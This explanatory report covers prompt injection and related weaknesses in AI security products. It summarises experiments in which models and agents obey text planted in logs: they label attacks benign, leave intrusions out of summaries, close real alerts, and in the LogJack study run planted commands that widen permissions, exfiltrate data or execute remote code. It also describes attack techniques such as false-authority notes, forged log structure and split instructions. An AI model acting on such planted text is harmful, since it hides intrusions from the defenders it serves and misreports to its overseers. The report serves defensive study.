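# Security weaknesses of the generative AI products that security vendors sell

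## What security vendors sell as generative AI, and where it can be attacked

Security vendors have been adding language models to their software since 2023. A language model continues or answers text, and it receives instructions and data together as one stream of text. Microsoft announced an early product in March 2023, and CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk now sell their own. Customers use these products to sort alerts, search logs and judge suspicious emails, and they increasingly let the software act on what it finds.

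In these products, an attacker can plant text that the model follows as instructions. The model can also reveal confidential records, the software around it has bugs like any other software, and someone with a login can use the tool against its owner. The evidence comes from confirmed flaws in security products on sale, flaws in general-purpose assistants that work the same way, and laboratory tests on imitations of security products. A flaw in a general-purpose assistant makes the same flaw likely in a security product but does not prove it is there. Laboratory tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its goal. Because each study uses its own definition of success, rates from different studies are seldom comparable.

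### The work of a security operations centre

Most of these products are sold to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of the data it examines comes from two older tools. The first, endpoint detection software, runs on each laptop and server. It records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and raises an alert when this activity resembles an attack. It can usually also disconnect a machine from the network, which is called containment. The second is the SIEM (security information and event management), a database where the SOC collects and searches logs and alerts from endpoints, mail servers, firewalls and login systems.

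In triage, an analyst takes an alert from the queue, searches the SIEM for what the same user or machine did before and after, and decides whether the alert is a false alarm. Analysts have a lot to triage; Microsoft (2025) counted more than 30 billion phishing emails aimed at its customers in 2024. Outsiders write much of the text that analysts examine. Someone who fails to log in still chooses the user name that the log records, and the sender of a phishing email writes all of its text. This mattered less before language models, because a database normally stores a strange user name and does nothing more with it. There were exceptions, such as the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, which let logged text cause code to run.

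When the system includes a model, the model reads that text. Microsoft's training material describes the steps in its Security Copilot. An analyst types a question, and a component called the orchestrator plans which data sources to consult. Connectors, which Microsoft calls plugins, fetch the logs, alerts, incidents and policies that seem relevant. Security Copilot adds them to the prompt (the text sent to the model), and the model writes a reply. Other software checks and formats the reply, which the analyst then sees with a log of the capabilities that produced it.

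These products can produce a label (malicious or harmless), a summary, a recommendation or a ready-made database search, and newer ones can also take actions. Microsoft says the models are not trained on customers' data, so whatever Security Copilot can report about an organisation has just come through those connectors or from the analyst. Both the usefulness of the answer and the exposure to attack depend on that text.

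### Five kinds of product

An assistant is a language model product that answers, summarises or recommends but does not act by itself. Security Copilot began as one. Microsoft (2023) announced it on 28 March 2023 as a combination of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's own security-specific model, and acknowledged in the same post that it "doesn't always get everything right." Foley's *Microsoft adds a 'Security Copilot' to its AI assistant line-up* (2023) describes it as looking and working like a chatbot. Early access followed in October 2023, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Copilot for Security GA Expected April 1* (2024) gives 1 April 2024 as the date of commercial release. Whether an assistant's output is wrong by accident or because of an attack, it does damage only if a person believes it.

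Agents remove some of that buffer. An agent is a language model product that also calls tools, such as searches, commands or account changes. The model only writes text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, detects tool requests in that text, runs the tools, returns the results to the model and determines which calls need a person's approval.

CrowdStrike, best known for endpoint detection, put such a product on general sale in February 2025. Charlotte AI Detection Triage sorts detections and closes the low-risk ones within limits that the customer sets. CrowdStrike advertises "over 98% accuracy", which a footnote defines as the share of triage decisions that match those of its in-house analysts. The system learned from the same team's past decisions, so a mistake that both make counts as a success. CrowdStrike also claims that the product saves more than 40 hours of work a week,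 which it calculates by multiplying the number of alerts by an estimated five minutes each. At that rate, 40 hours is 480 alerts, so at 98% agreement the analysts would have decided differently on about ten alerts a week. Neither figure covers alerts that an attacker wrote to mislead.

Palo Alto Networks followed in late 2025 with Cortex AgentiX, the successor to its product for automating security procedures. According to Techzine's *Palo Alto Cortex AgentiX gives SOAR much-needed AI update*, it came with ready-made agents for investigating emails, endpoints and network security, and a builder that lets customers assemble their own from more than 1,000 integrations.

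Connectors are products in which the vendor supplies the data and the customer brings the model. They rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to tools and data. An MCP server exposes those tools and data to the model. Splunk, a Cisco company whose platform many SOCs use as their SIEM, released its MCP server to all customers on 4 February 2026 (Lialias, 2026, *Splunk Platform*). An analyst can now use an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to search their company's logs.

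Radidiya describes the current version's controls in *Splunk MCP Server 2.0*. Each tool runs with the permissions of the user who called it, the server checks every search against a list of safe commands, and the five new tools for alerts are read-only. These controls apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program should have only the permissions its task needs. However, an agent that works for a senior analyst can still read everything the analyst can, and Splunk suggests pairing the server with connections to other systems such as Jira and ServiceNow. Splunk's list of safe commands does not restrict what the agent does in those systems. An MCP server is also ordinary software, so it can have the kind of flaw that is assigned a CVE (a public identifier) and a CVSS score (a severity rating from 0 to 10).

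Code review and penetration testing agents look for weaknesses before attackers find them. Code review agents read source code and report likely flaws, while penetration testing agents attack a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft used Security Copilot to speed up a search that uncovered several vulnerabilities in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer before its operating system loads. Techzine reports that Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS 2.0, which went on sale the day AgentiX was announced, includes agents that try more than 500 attack methods against AI systems. Such tools routinely read material written by strangers, which is risky when they also have permission to run commands.

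Prisma AIRS is also an example of a guardrail, a filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks suspected attacks. Microsoft planned a similar feature for May 2025, when Defender was to start detecting indirect prompt injection in applications that customers build themselves. Many guardrails are themselves trained models, so they too must process the attacker's text to classify it, and their accuracy has to be measured.

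### From answering to acting

Vendors describe a shift since 2023 from chatbots to agents. CrowdStrike (2025) contrasted its new agents with "ask-and-respond" copilots, and Lialias called 2024 the year of the chatbot and 2026 the year of agents. These are marketing claims, but the launch dates support them. In March 2025, two years after announcing the Security Copilot assistant, Microsoft announced eleven agents for it, six of its own and five from partners. At the RSA security conference that spring, CrowdStrike presented workflows in which a model can determine whether to contain a device under company policy. That November, Microsoft added more than 40 agents, including 12 of its own in preview, to the 37 already available, according to its *Agents built into your workflow* (2025), and customers had built more than 370 for themselves.

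Microsoft announced at the same time that Security Copilot would be included in Microsoft 365 E5, a broad subscription that large organisations buy for many reasons. Existing Security Copilot customers with E5 got it immediately, and other E5 customers were to get 30 days' notice before activation. Some organisations will therefore have acquired a security agent without looking for one.

A buyer can't tell from the word "agent" how much a product does on its own. Microsoft defines agents as ranging from simple prompt-and-response tools to partly autonomous ones, and says that their actions require approval from a user or administrator. One of its March 2025 agents recommends changes to access rules, which a person applies with a click, and another helps install Windows updates once an administrator agrees. Many of these products therefore still recommend actions for a person to approve, and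 approval doesn't guarantee that the person has read the recommendation carefully.

The performance figures mostly cover ordinary conditions. Microsoft reports that in its own trial with simulated phishing, analysts found malicious emails up to 550% faster with its phishing agent. The documentation is vaguer about deliberate attacks. Microsoft claims "strong protection rates across adversarial scenarios" but gives no number.

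### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its writer has no authority to give one. In the direct form, the attacker types the text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early case in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them and asking what was written above. In the indirect form, the text is in material the model reads, such as a log, file or email, so the attacker doesn't need access to the product. The indirect form is more troubling for a SOC because its job is to collect material that attackers may have written.

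Web developers will recognise the pattern from SQL injection, an attack on databases that programs query in the language SQL. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's name into SQL text, a visitor can enter a "name" with punctuation that ends the value early, and the database then executes the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends a fixed query with an empty slot, and the database interprets the command before the name goes into the slot, so nothing in the name can become a command.

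A language model has no such slot. It only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, as David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). That text includes the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved log lines. Developers can put markers around the log lines, train the model to give them less authority, or scan them for suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but the markers are only more text, and training gives the model a tendency rather than a fixed rule like the database's.

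David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks it can't be repaired as ordinary confused deputies can, so designers should limit what it can do.

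He also repeats a rule from a public exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule makes good sense for a shopping assistant but causes serious problems in a SOC. A triage agent would have no privileges while reading emails from unknown senders, because those senders have none, so it could neither look up the recipient's other mail nor close the alert. A vendor can split the job between components or involve a person, but either change removes some of the convenience that sells the product.

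### Early warnings and the current list of risks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, before the first of these products appeared. In its launch post of March 2023, Microsoft discussed mistakes and the privacy of customers' data but did not mention prompt injection.

Practitioners were uneasy at the time, mostly about business software in general. An article in The Stack from about May 2023 grouped their worries into two kinds, that companies would open holes in existing products by connecting models to corporate data and that employees would paste secrets into chatbots. Samsung had just restricted such tools after a leak of the second kind. Boaz Gelbord, chief security officer at Akamai, pointed out that companies had no real forensic way to trace data leaked through AI. Ryan Kovar of Splunk, in the same article, was more enthusiastic about what the models could do for defenders.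 The NCSC also issued an early warning. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* summarises its advice on building models into other services, which included prompt injection among the major risks. David C later found the comparison with SQL injection too comforting.

The usual reference today is a ranked list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes guidance for developers. OWASP (2026) issued the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

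1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
4. supply chain risks, such as a tampered third-party model
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, for instance running up the owner's computing bill
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure, the disclosure of system instructions and tool descriptions
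9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search systems that feed a model
10. improper output handling, where other software trusts what the model wrote

Excessive agency rose from sixth place, which fits the turn towards agents. Prompt injection kept first place because of practitioners' votes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that these votes carried three quarters of the weight, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases carried the rest. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident counts would look the same if practitioners overrated the danger, or if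 the databases, which exist to catalogue flaws in particular pieces of software, were poorly suited to recording a weakness of models in general.

The gap is reversed for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which is near the top in the incident record. A triage agent can misinform by labeling a real intrusion "harmless", even if no attacker caused the error. OWASP has also kept a separate list for agents since December 2025. Both lists apply to a product like Charlotte, which is a model inside an application that also takes actions.

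### The path of the data

The table shows the path of one record from the outside world to a decision. Exfiltration, in the last two rows, means moving data to a place the attacker controls.

| Stage | What happens | What can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world → log, mailbox or code store | An attacker's user name, email or file becomes a stored record | Indirect prompt injection |
| Store → connector or MCP server | Software fetches the records that seem relevant | Software flaws; leakage, if permissions are too wide |
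| User → question box | An analyst types a request | Misuse by an insider or a thief with a stolen login; direct prompt injection |
| Instructions + question + records → model | Everything becomes one stream of text, and the model continues it | Nothing new, but planted text can take effect here |
| Model → harness | Software checks the reply, displays it or runs the tool it asks for | Software flaws; leakage, if a displayed link or image carries out exfiltration |
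| Harness → person, ticket or action | Someone reads a verdict, or the agent closes an alert, isolates a machine or changes an account | Misuse of the agent's permissions; leakage, if a message or tool call carries out exfiltration |

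## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

A web server logs almost every request it receives, including those from people trying to break in. Suppose an attacker probes a company's public website by typing database commands into its search box. The attacker controls several parts of that request, including the page address, which contains the search term, and the User-Agent header, which normally gives the browser's name and version but can contain any text. If the attacker tries to log in, they also choose the user name.

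The server copies these values into its log, and a collector passes the line to the SIEM, which sorts it into named fields. A detection rule may spot the database command and raise an alert. When an analyst asks the assistant what happened, the connector fetches the line and those around it, and software turns the fields back into text for the prompt, for example by writing each field's name next to its value. If the stranger had added a sentence to the browser name claiming that the security team approved this traffic, the model would receive that sentence too, even though all the software had worked as intended.

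Researchers first studied indirect prompt injection mostly in web pages and documents, where the attacker has to leave a file somewhere and wait for a victim's assistant to open it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that logs remove this difficulty because the defender records hostile requests on purpose. Delivery therefore takes the attacker no effort, and one request can carry both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to hide it.

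Cloud storage has the same problem, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system that sets up fake cloud resources and uses a language model to investigate anyone who accesses them. Whoever uploads or requests a file chooses its name, and an accurate log shows that name to everyone who reads it. Decoys make this worse because one that accepts uploads lets an intruder write whatever they like, knowing that a defender will probably read it.

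Strange text in a log is often the evidence itself, so a SOC can't just delete it the way a company can delete a suspicious document from its file store and lose little.

### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

The attacker in this study is an outsider who can send traffic to the company's public services. They have no login and can't alter a log once the company has stored it. They know that a language model will read the logs, but they don't know its instructions. The model has no tools, so the attacker can at most make it give a wrong answer, which can still delay a response or lead an analyst to stop investigating too early.

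Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text:

- Direct override: a plain order to ignore earlier instructions and call the log benign.
- Persona hijack: a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from a SOC administrator.
- Context manipulation: forged structure, such as a fake marker for the end of the log followed by a fake verdict.
- Obfuscated payload: an order with a prefix that makes it look encoded.

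Despite its name, the last kind uses ordinary English after the prefix, so the test shows little about instructions that an attacker has actually encoded.

The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It had to label a log, summarise it or recommend a response. Each task used 200 generated logs, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious logs covered six kinds of activity, including database attacks, password guessing with stolen credentials, and scanning. A program added the planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious log.

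They also compared four ways of handling the logs. In the "naive" version, they pasted the fields straight into the prompt. In the "structured" version, they put each field between labelled tags and told the model that the values were untrusted data. The "sanitized" version added a filter that replaced likely injection phrases. The "constrained" version kept the tags but not the filter, and limited the answer to one of three labels or one of a few prewritten sentences. With four attacks, four defences and three tasks, there were 48 combinations.

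The table gives Pandey and Bhujang's success rates for the two kinds of planted text that worked best. The text succeeded if the model gave a benign label, recommended doing nothing or not escalating, or wrote a summary that accepted the planted text or left out the attack.

| Defence | Label: false authority | Label: forged structure | Summary: false authority | Summary: forged structure | Response: false authority | Response: forged structure |
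|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Structured | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Sanitized | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Constrained | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

Without a defence, false claims of authority led the model to label about 82 of 120 malicious logs as benign. Telling the model that the fields were untrusted cut this to 18. Forged structure spoiled about 115 of 120 summaries, and it still spoiled about 46 when the model could only choose among prewritten sentences.

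Direct overrides never caused a malicious log to be labelled benign under any defence. They succeeded somewhat more often on other tasks, reaching 15% on summaries with the keyword filter. Text that only looked encoded failed in all twelve combinations tested.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of a model, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against the undefended classifier, but the actual rate was zero. A vendor that tests its product only with the phrase "ignore previous instructions" could easily conclude that the product is safe.

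The study's headline average falls from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with constrained output. However, that average gives equal weight to all four kinds of text, including the one that never worked. An attacker who has read the paper would skip that one. If we take only the most successful kind for each task, the average is about 68% without a defence and 30% with constrained output. With the keyword filter it is 26%, so constrained output, which the paper calls its strongest defence, may not be the strongest against someone who chooses well. (The gap between 26% and 30% is small enough to be chance.)

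### Summaries that leave out the attack

A summary can mislead in more ways than a label, which is either right or wrong. The model selects which details to include and how much doubt to express. It can describe a database attack as an unusual request, or give the time and the page but omit the attack. It can also list the facts accurately and then wrongly conclude that no action is needed.

Pandey and Bhujang therefore counted explicit benign labels separately from successful attacks. With no defence, 96% of forged-structure attacks succeeded, but 0% produced an explicit benign label. They conclude that monitoring only for the label "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures.

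The conclusion seems right, but the two figures need careful reading. The paper prints only one summary of this kind, in which the log entry "has been classified as benign", yet the table lists explicit benign labels at 0% for forged structure under every defence. The count therefore used a narrower test than whether the word "benign" appeared, and some of the 96% may have been easier to catch than the figures imply.

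Searching for a different word wouldn't help much, since nothing in an incomplete summary marks it as incomplete. A monitor would have to compare the summary with the original record. For example, if a rule for database attacks raised the alert, ordinary software could hold the summary for human review unless it mentions a database attack. Pandey and Bhujang similarly suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any benign judgement. The analyst would then at least see that the reassuring part came from the browser name. Without those citations, the analyst has little reason to look, because the summary exists to save them from reading the log.

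### What the experiment can and can't establish

Every log was synthetic. The field names and attack scenarios follow two public research datasets, but a program wrote the contents from templates. The logs also seem to have been easy to classify, since gpt-4o-mini recognised every malicious log under every defence with two of the four kinds of inserted text.

gpt-4o-mini does worse on established test data with no planted text. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares models on security incident work. In it, gpt-4o-mini missed 7 of 50 real attacks in one dataset and classified 75% of the alerts correctly overall, compared with 98% for GPT-5 and 96% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On 35 alerts from CIC-IDS2017, one of the datasets whose format Pandey and Bhujang borrowed, gpt-4o-mini scored 51%, mostly because it classified harmless alerts as threats. The main study therefore tests a weak model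 on obvious evidence. How this biases the result is unclear, because a stronger model might recognize a false claim, but fainter evidence might also be easier to dismiss.

The published tables cover only the malicious logs. The test also included 80 harmless logs to catch any defence that labels everything malicious, which would score perfectly on attack success but be useless in a SOC. Without the results for the harmless logs, readers can't tell how much extra work each defence creates for analysts.

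Pandey and Bhujang give margins of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for the main figures. The fall from 68% to 15% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 15% and 22% could easily be. The margins are calculated as if the 120 logs were independent, and they are probably too narrow because all the logs came from templates for six kinds of activity. They also don't account for how different wording in the planted text or in the instructions to the model could change the results.

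The oddest result is the rise from 15% to 33% when constrained output is added to structured prompting. The choice of logs can't explain a rise that large, and false authority also shows a smaller rise in the response task, from 11% to 20%. The paper gives two reasons. The constraint applies only after the model has written its answer, so it can't stop the model from reading the false claim. And when the model has only a "binary choice", its deference to authority makes it choose benign more often.

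This doesn't fit the paper's description of the experiment. The model chose from three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious), so the choice wasn't binary. If software merely tidied the answer afterwards, the model received the same prompt as in the structured version. It should then have made nearly the same judgements, because the experiment used a setting that removes most randomness. The late timing might explain why the constraint didn't help, but it can't explain why failures doubled.

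Software that turned the model's "suspicious" answers into "benign" would probably explain only part of the rise. That explanation needs about 22 such logs, and the paper reports downgrades, presumably from malicious to suspicious, in fewer than 8% of cases in every classification test, which is under 10 logs. The constrained version may also have changed the prompt, for instance by listing the permitted labels. Comparing the model's raw answers in the two versions would settle this. The rise looks real for this set-up, but its cause is unknown. A vendor can still use fixed answers to keep an attacker's text off the analyst's screen, but shouldn't expect them to stop the model from choosing the wrong answer.

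### A confirmed case in Google's cloud assistant

Gemini Cloud Assist is a general assistant for administrators who run systems on Google's cloud, and one of its features explains log entries. It is not a security product, but it reads logs the way a SOC assistant does. The security company Tenable found that strangers could plant instructions in those logs. Tenable rated the flaw as medium in its advisory *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (19 March 2025).

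Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes the test at greater length, and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered it that September. The researchers set up a mock victim with a small web service on Google's cloud and sent it a request with instructions in the User-Agent header. The planted text imitated the end of the field so that the rest appeared to be outside the log entry. Pandey and Bhujang later called a similar technique context manipulation. Google's logging service stored the request as usual. The researchers then played the victim and asked Gemini about the log, and its summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link.

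Gemini could read the poisoned entry when the victim clicked a button to have it explained, or fetch it on its own to answer an ordinary question about recent activity or a failing app. The interface shortened the prompt details by default, so the victim saw the planted instructions only after expanding them. The attacker didn't need an account, only a target service that accepts requests from the internet. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google cloud service as possible entry points and notes that an attacker could send the same text to many companies at once.

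Tenable showed the phishing link working. It also argued that an attacker could have told Gemini to look up the victim's cloud resources or misconfigured permissions and put the findings into a link, since Gemini had permission to query them. Tenable says only that this "should be possible", so the evidence for it is weaker than for the phishing link. The risk is greater when the software can change things as well as look them up. In a demonstration reported by SC Media, a coding agent read malicious instructions in a browser name and rewrote a website's DNS records.

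Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said that it had fixed it on 5 March 2025, 76 days later. The fix stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links. This closes the route that Tenable demonstrated, and it is a sensible change because a log summary rarely needs a link. But it affects only what the user sees. Tenable's description doesn't suggest that the model now processes log text differently, so this fix alone wouldn't prevent a summary from leaving out an attack.

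### Tests on a home-made SOC chatbot

Tom Neaves, a consultant at SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company Trustwave, tested the idea on security work in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025). He told several unnamed language models that they were chatbots helping SOC analysts, then gave them log extracts to summarise. He ran the tests in a laboratory on an imitation rather than a SIEM on sale, and his instructions to the models were two sentences long, with no warning about untrusted text.

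In the first test, the browser name contained an instruction to replace the sender's network address with another and not mention the change. The summary gave the false address. The same trick worked when he put the text in the requested URL, and it worked on a different model when he put the text in the user name of a failed remote login.

A third test used failed Windows logins. It appears in the updated version of the post on the site of LevelBlue, Trustwave's new owner. Neaves sent 120 characters in the user name and another 120 in the domain field, and Windows recorded all 240, although the documentation he found had led him to expect a 20-character limit on user names. He used the planted text to make the login attempt appear to come from a payroll computer. The model included the false computer name and network address in its summary and recommended that the analyst investigate that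 address.

That last detail makes the attack more useful than simple concealment, because an analyst who follows the recommendation spends time on the wrong machine while the real attack continues. Neaves told Microsoft about the long fields before he published, and Microsoft replied that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate repair. This is understandable from Microsoft's point of view, since a long user name in a log is harmless until another product gives it to a language model.

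Neaves's blunt orders worked, whereas blunt orders mostly failed in Pandey and Bhujang's study. The difference may come from the models, the missing warnings or the request itself, since Neaves asked for a changed detail in a summary rather than a verdict that contradicted the evidence. He published one successful response for each test and no success rates, so his results show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

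### Results on other and newer models

Several studies from 2026 tested hidden instructions on different models, and their success rates vary widely. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output, and 83.4% succeeded on average under baseline conditions. The researchers also split instructions across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only harmless fragments. These split attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. Layered defences reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

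At the other end, the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 362 successes in 2,250 runs on five open-source models, or 16.1%. Neither figure is a good estimate for any particular product.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested four models stronger than gpt-4o-mini: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B. The study placed misleading text in alerts, logs, tickets and stored notes, and gave each model 64 poisoned cases per task. With no defence, Grok assigned the wrong severity in 56% of cases, Claude in 53%, Gemini in 34% and Qwen in 27%.

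These "attack success" figures include mistakes that a model would have made anyway. A better measure is the share of cases that a model got right with clean evidence but wrong with poisoned evidence, which ranged from 19% to 25% across the four models. For Qwen with the paper's full defence, however, this share is higher than the total failure rate, which would be impossible if both came from the same cases. The measure still suggests that much of Claude's 53% had nothing to do with the attack.

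Dai and Guerra-Manzanares found that summaries held up better than severity labels, with failure rates between 8% and 23%. Pandey and Bhujang found the opposite, probably in large part because they scored the tasks differently. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares accepted a summary if it covered half of the required points and didn't rely on the planted text, but a severity label had to match exactly, so "high" in place of "critical" counted as a failure. Pandey and Bhujang failed a summary if it softened the attack, but failed a label only if it was "benign". It is too early to tell a SOC that either task is safer to automate.

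The StateFence study also tested whether removing suspicious text helps. Filtering made every model worse at assigning severity labels. Claude's failure rate rose from 53% to 73%, apparently because the filter removed evidence along with the instructions. Filtering also hurt the extraction of indicators of compromise, the addresses and file names that identify an attack and that a SOC then searches for elsewhere. The strings that look most like an attack are often the ones the analyst needs, and with the filter the study had designed for summaries, the models completed only 39% to 58% of these extraction tasks.

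The most informative test on 2026 models is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale simulated a large company's network with 35 log sources and had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, decide which alerts an analyst should see. The models could close the rest. Both had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data.

Fixed phrases, such as fake tool calls and orders to ignore instructions, caused flash-lite to close only one case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model play the attacker. This model wrote text for a field that a real intruder could control, was told only whether the alert had been closed, and tried again. Of the 27 attacks that flash-lite had caught without interference, the attacking model got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% of 24 attacks closed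 at the first attempt and no more in the next three.

The successful texts contained no instructions. One described a debugging tool as authorised for an urgent repair, and another put a ticket number in the box where users justify their access. Such lies could also fool a person. Warning the model to treat the field as data doesn't help, because it already does so and still accepts the false claim as true. The false-authority notes in Pandey and Bhujang's study worked partly the same way, since most of their effect came from a claim that someone had already approved the traffic.

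A real attacker would usually have a harder time than Canale's, because a SOC doesn't tell outsiders whether it closed an alert. The attacker could guess from whether anyone blocks them, but that is slower and less reliable. However, they could buy or build a similar product and practise on it first.

The models' own mistakes were a larger problem in his simulation than planted text. Without any attacker interference, flash-lite left 17 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12, so an attacker may not need to plant text for a model to overlook an intrusion. Both models also removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why a SOC would be tempted to use them.

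Canale got better results when fixed rules limited what the model could close. In three simulated periods, the rules sent 102 of 127 detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, partly because most attacks had raised several alerts and the model left at least one open. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this version and failed each time. Seven is a small sample, though, and in three new simulated periods Gemini 4 lost four attacks without any planted text.

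Simulations leave out a step in real SOCs, where software shortens, renames and drops fields before a model sees them. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON security conference in 2026, uses a production SIEM to record which attacker-controlled fields survive this processing and which agents they can steer. It also lists an outcome that most of the other studies don't measure, in which the planted text leaves the agent unable to reach any conclusion. An attacker who can't persuade the model that an intrusion is harmless might settle for that, at least until an analyst picks up the alert by hand.

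## When the assistant can act: from a log entry to a command

Most of the models in those experiments could do nothing worse than give a wrong answer, although Canale's could also close alerts. An agent with wider permissions can lock an account, disconnect a laptop or run a command on a server, so planted text can do damage before anyone reads the agent's report.

### How an agent works through an alert

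Suppose endpoint software raises an alert about an unfamiliar program on an employee's laptop. The harness sends the model the alert, its instructions and a list of tools. The model plans a first step and writes a request to search the SIEM for the program's name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the prompt, and the model processes the whole prompt again before it requests the next tool. It might look up the employee's recent logins, have the harness disconnect the laptop, and write a report. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools or reaches a limit that the developer set.

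*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares several designs for triage agents on a live SIEM. One of them, ReAct, is a loop in which each tool result guides the next action. The design is useful because nobody has to predict which records an investigation will need, but it also gives an attacker more openings, since every tool result can carry planted text. That text normally stays in the prompt, so a sentence returned by the second search can still influence an account change at the sixth step. An attacker can also use planted text to steer the agent toward records that contain more of it.

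An agent's permissions determine how much damage an attacker can do through it. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* applies the confused deputy problem to agents that run IT systems. These agents have legitimate access to deployment systems and network controllers, but they base their decisions on tickets, chat transcripts and logs that an attacker can influence.

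The agent might ignore a real attack, for example by closing the alert or adding the attacker's address to a trusted list. It might also respond to an attack that isn't happening and disconnect the company's own mail server, so someone who wants to cause an outage could get the defender's agent to do it. Older automated defences had a simpler version of this problem, since an attacker could sometimes forge an innocent party's address and get a firewall to block that address. An agent can usually take more actions, and ordinary sentences can influence which one it picks.

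### The LogJack experiment

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents run planted commands that they read. The test used 42 texts covering five kinds of record on Amazon's cloud: application logs, error reports, output from software builds, audit events and logs from small on-demand programs. Planted commands appeared in 32 of the texts, and the other ten were harmless controls. As in Pandey and Bhujang's study, the attacker needs no special access. A user whose input crashes an application can often get that input into the error message, and the agent reads it when someone asks what went wrong.

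Some of the planted commands would have given an account more permissions, sent data out or changed settings. Others would have downloaded and run the attacker's own program, which is called remote code execution. A few texts openly announced that they were overriding the system, while others looked like routine repair notes and cited a made-up procedure number. An agent assigned to make repairs could obey these notes without abandoning its task.

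Shah's harness had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. It intercepted every command instead of running it, so a model counted as running a command when it asked to. Each trial ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns. Eight models each saw the 32 attack texts five times, which makes 160 trials per model under each of three instructions:

- The "active" instruction said that the agent could investigate and fix problems.
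- The "passive" instruction added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.
- The "encouraged" instruction told it to carry out a fix as soon as it found one.

The study has three measures. The first, detection, is the share of trials in which the model recognised the injection. The second counts trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The third counts any dangerous command, including those the model composed itself. The table gives Shah's results under the active instruction, with the controls in the last column.

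| Model | Detected the injection | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2% | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 8.8% | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 10.0% | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.2% | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
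| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Wording made a large difference. GPT-4o did not follow one of the obvious texts in any of five trials, but followed one with a fake procedure number in all five. Devstral ran a planted command that widened an account's permissions, saying that the logs documented the solution. Shah also found that commercial guardrails missed nearly all of these texts when they were inside a log.

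Six of the eight models ran remote code under the active instruction. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials. Neither Claude model did so under any instruction.

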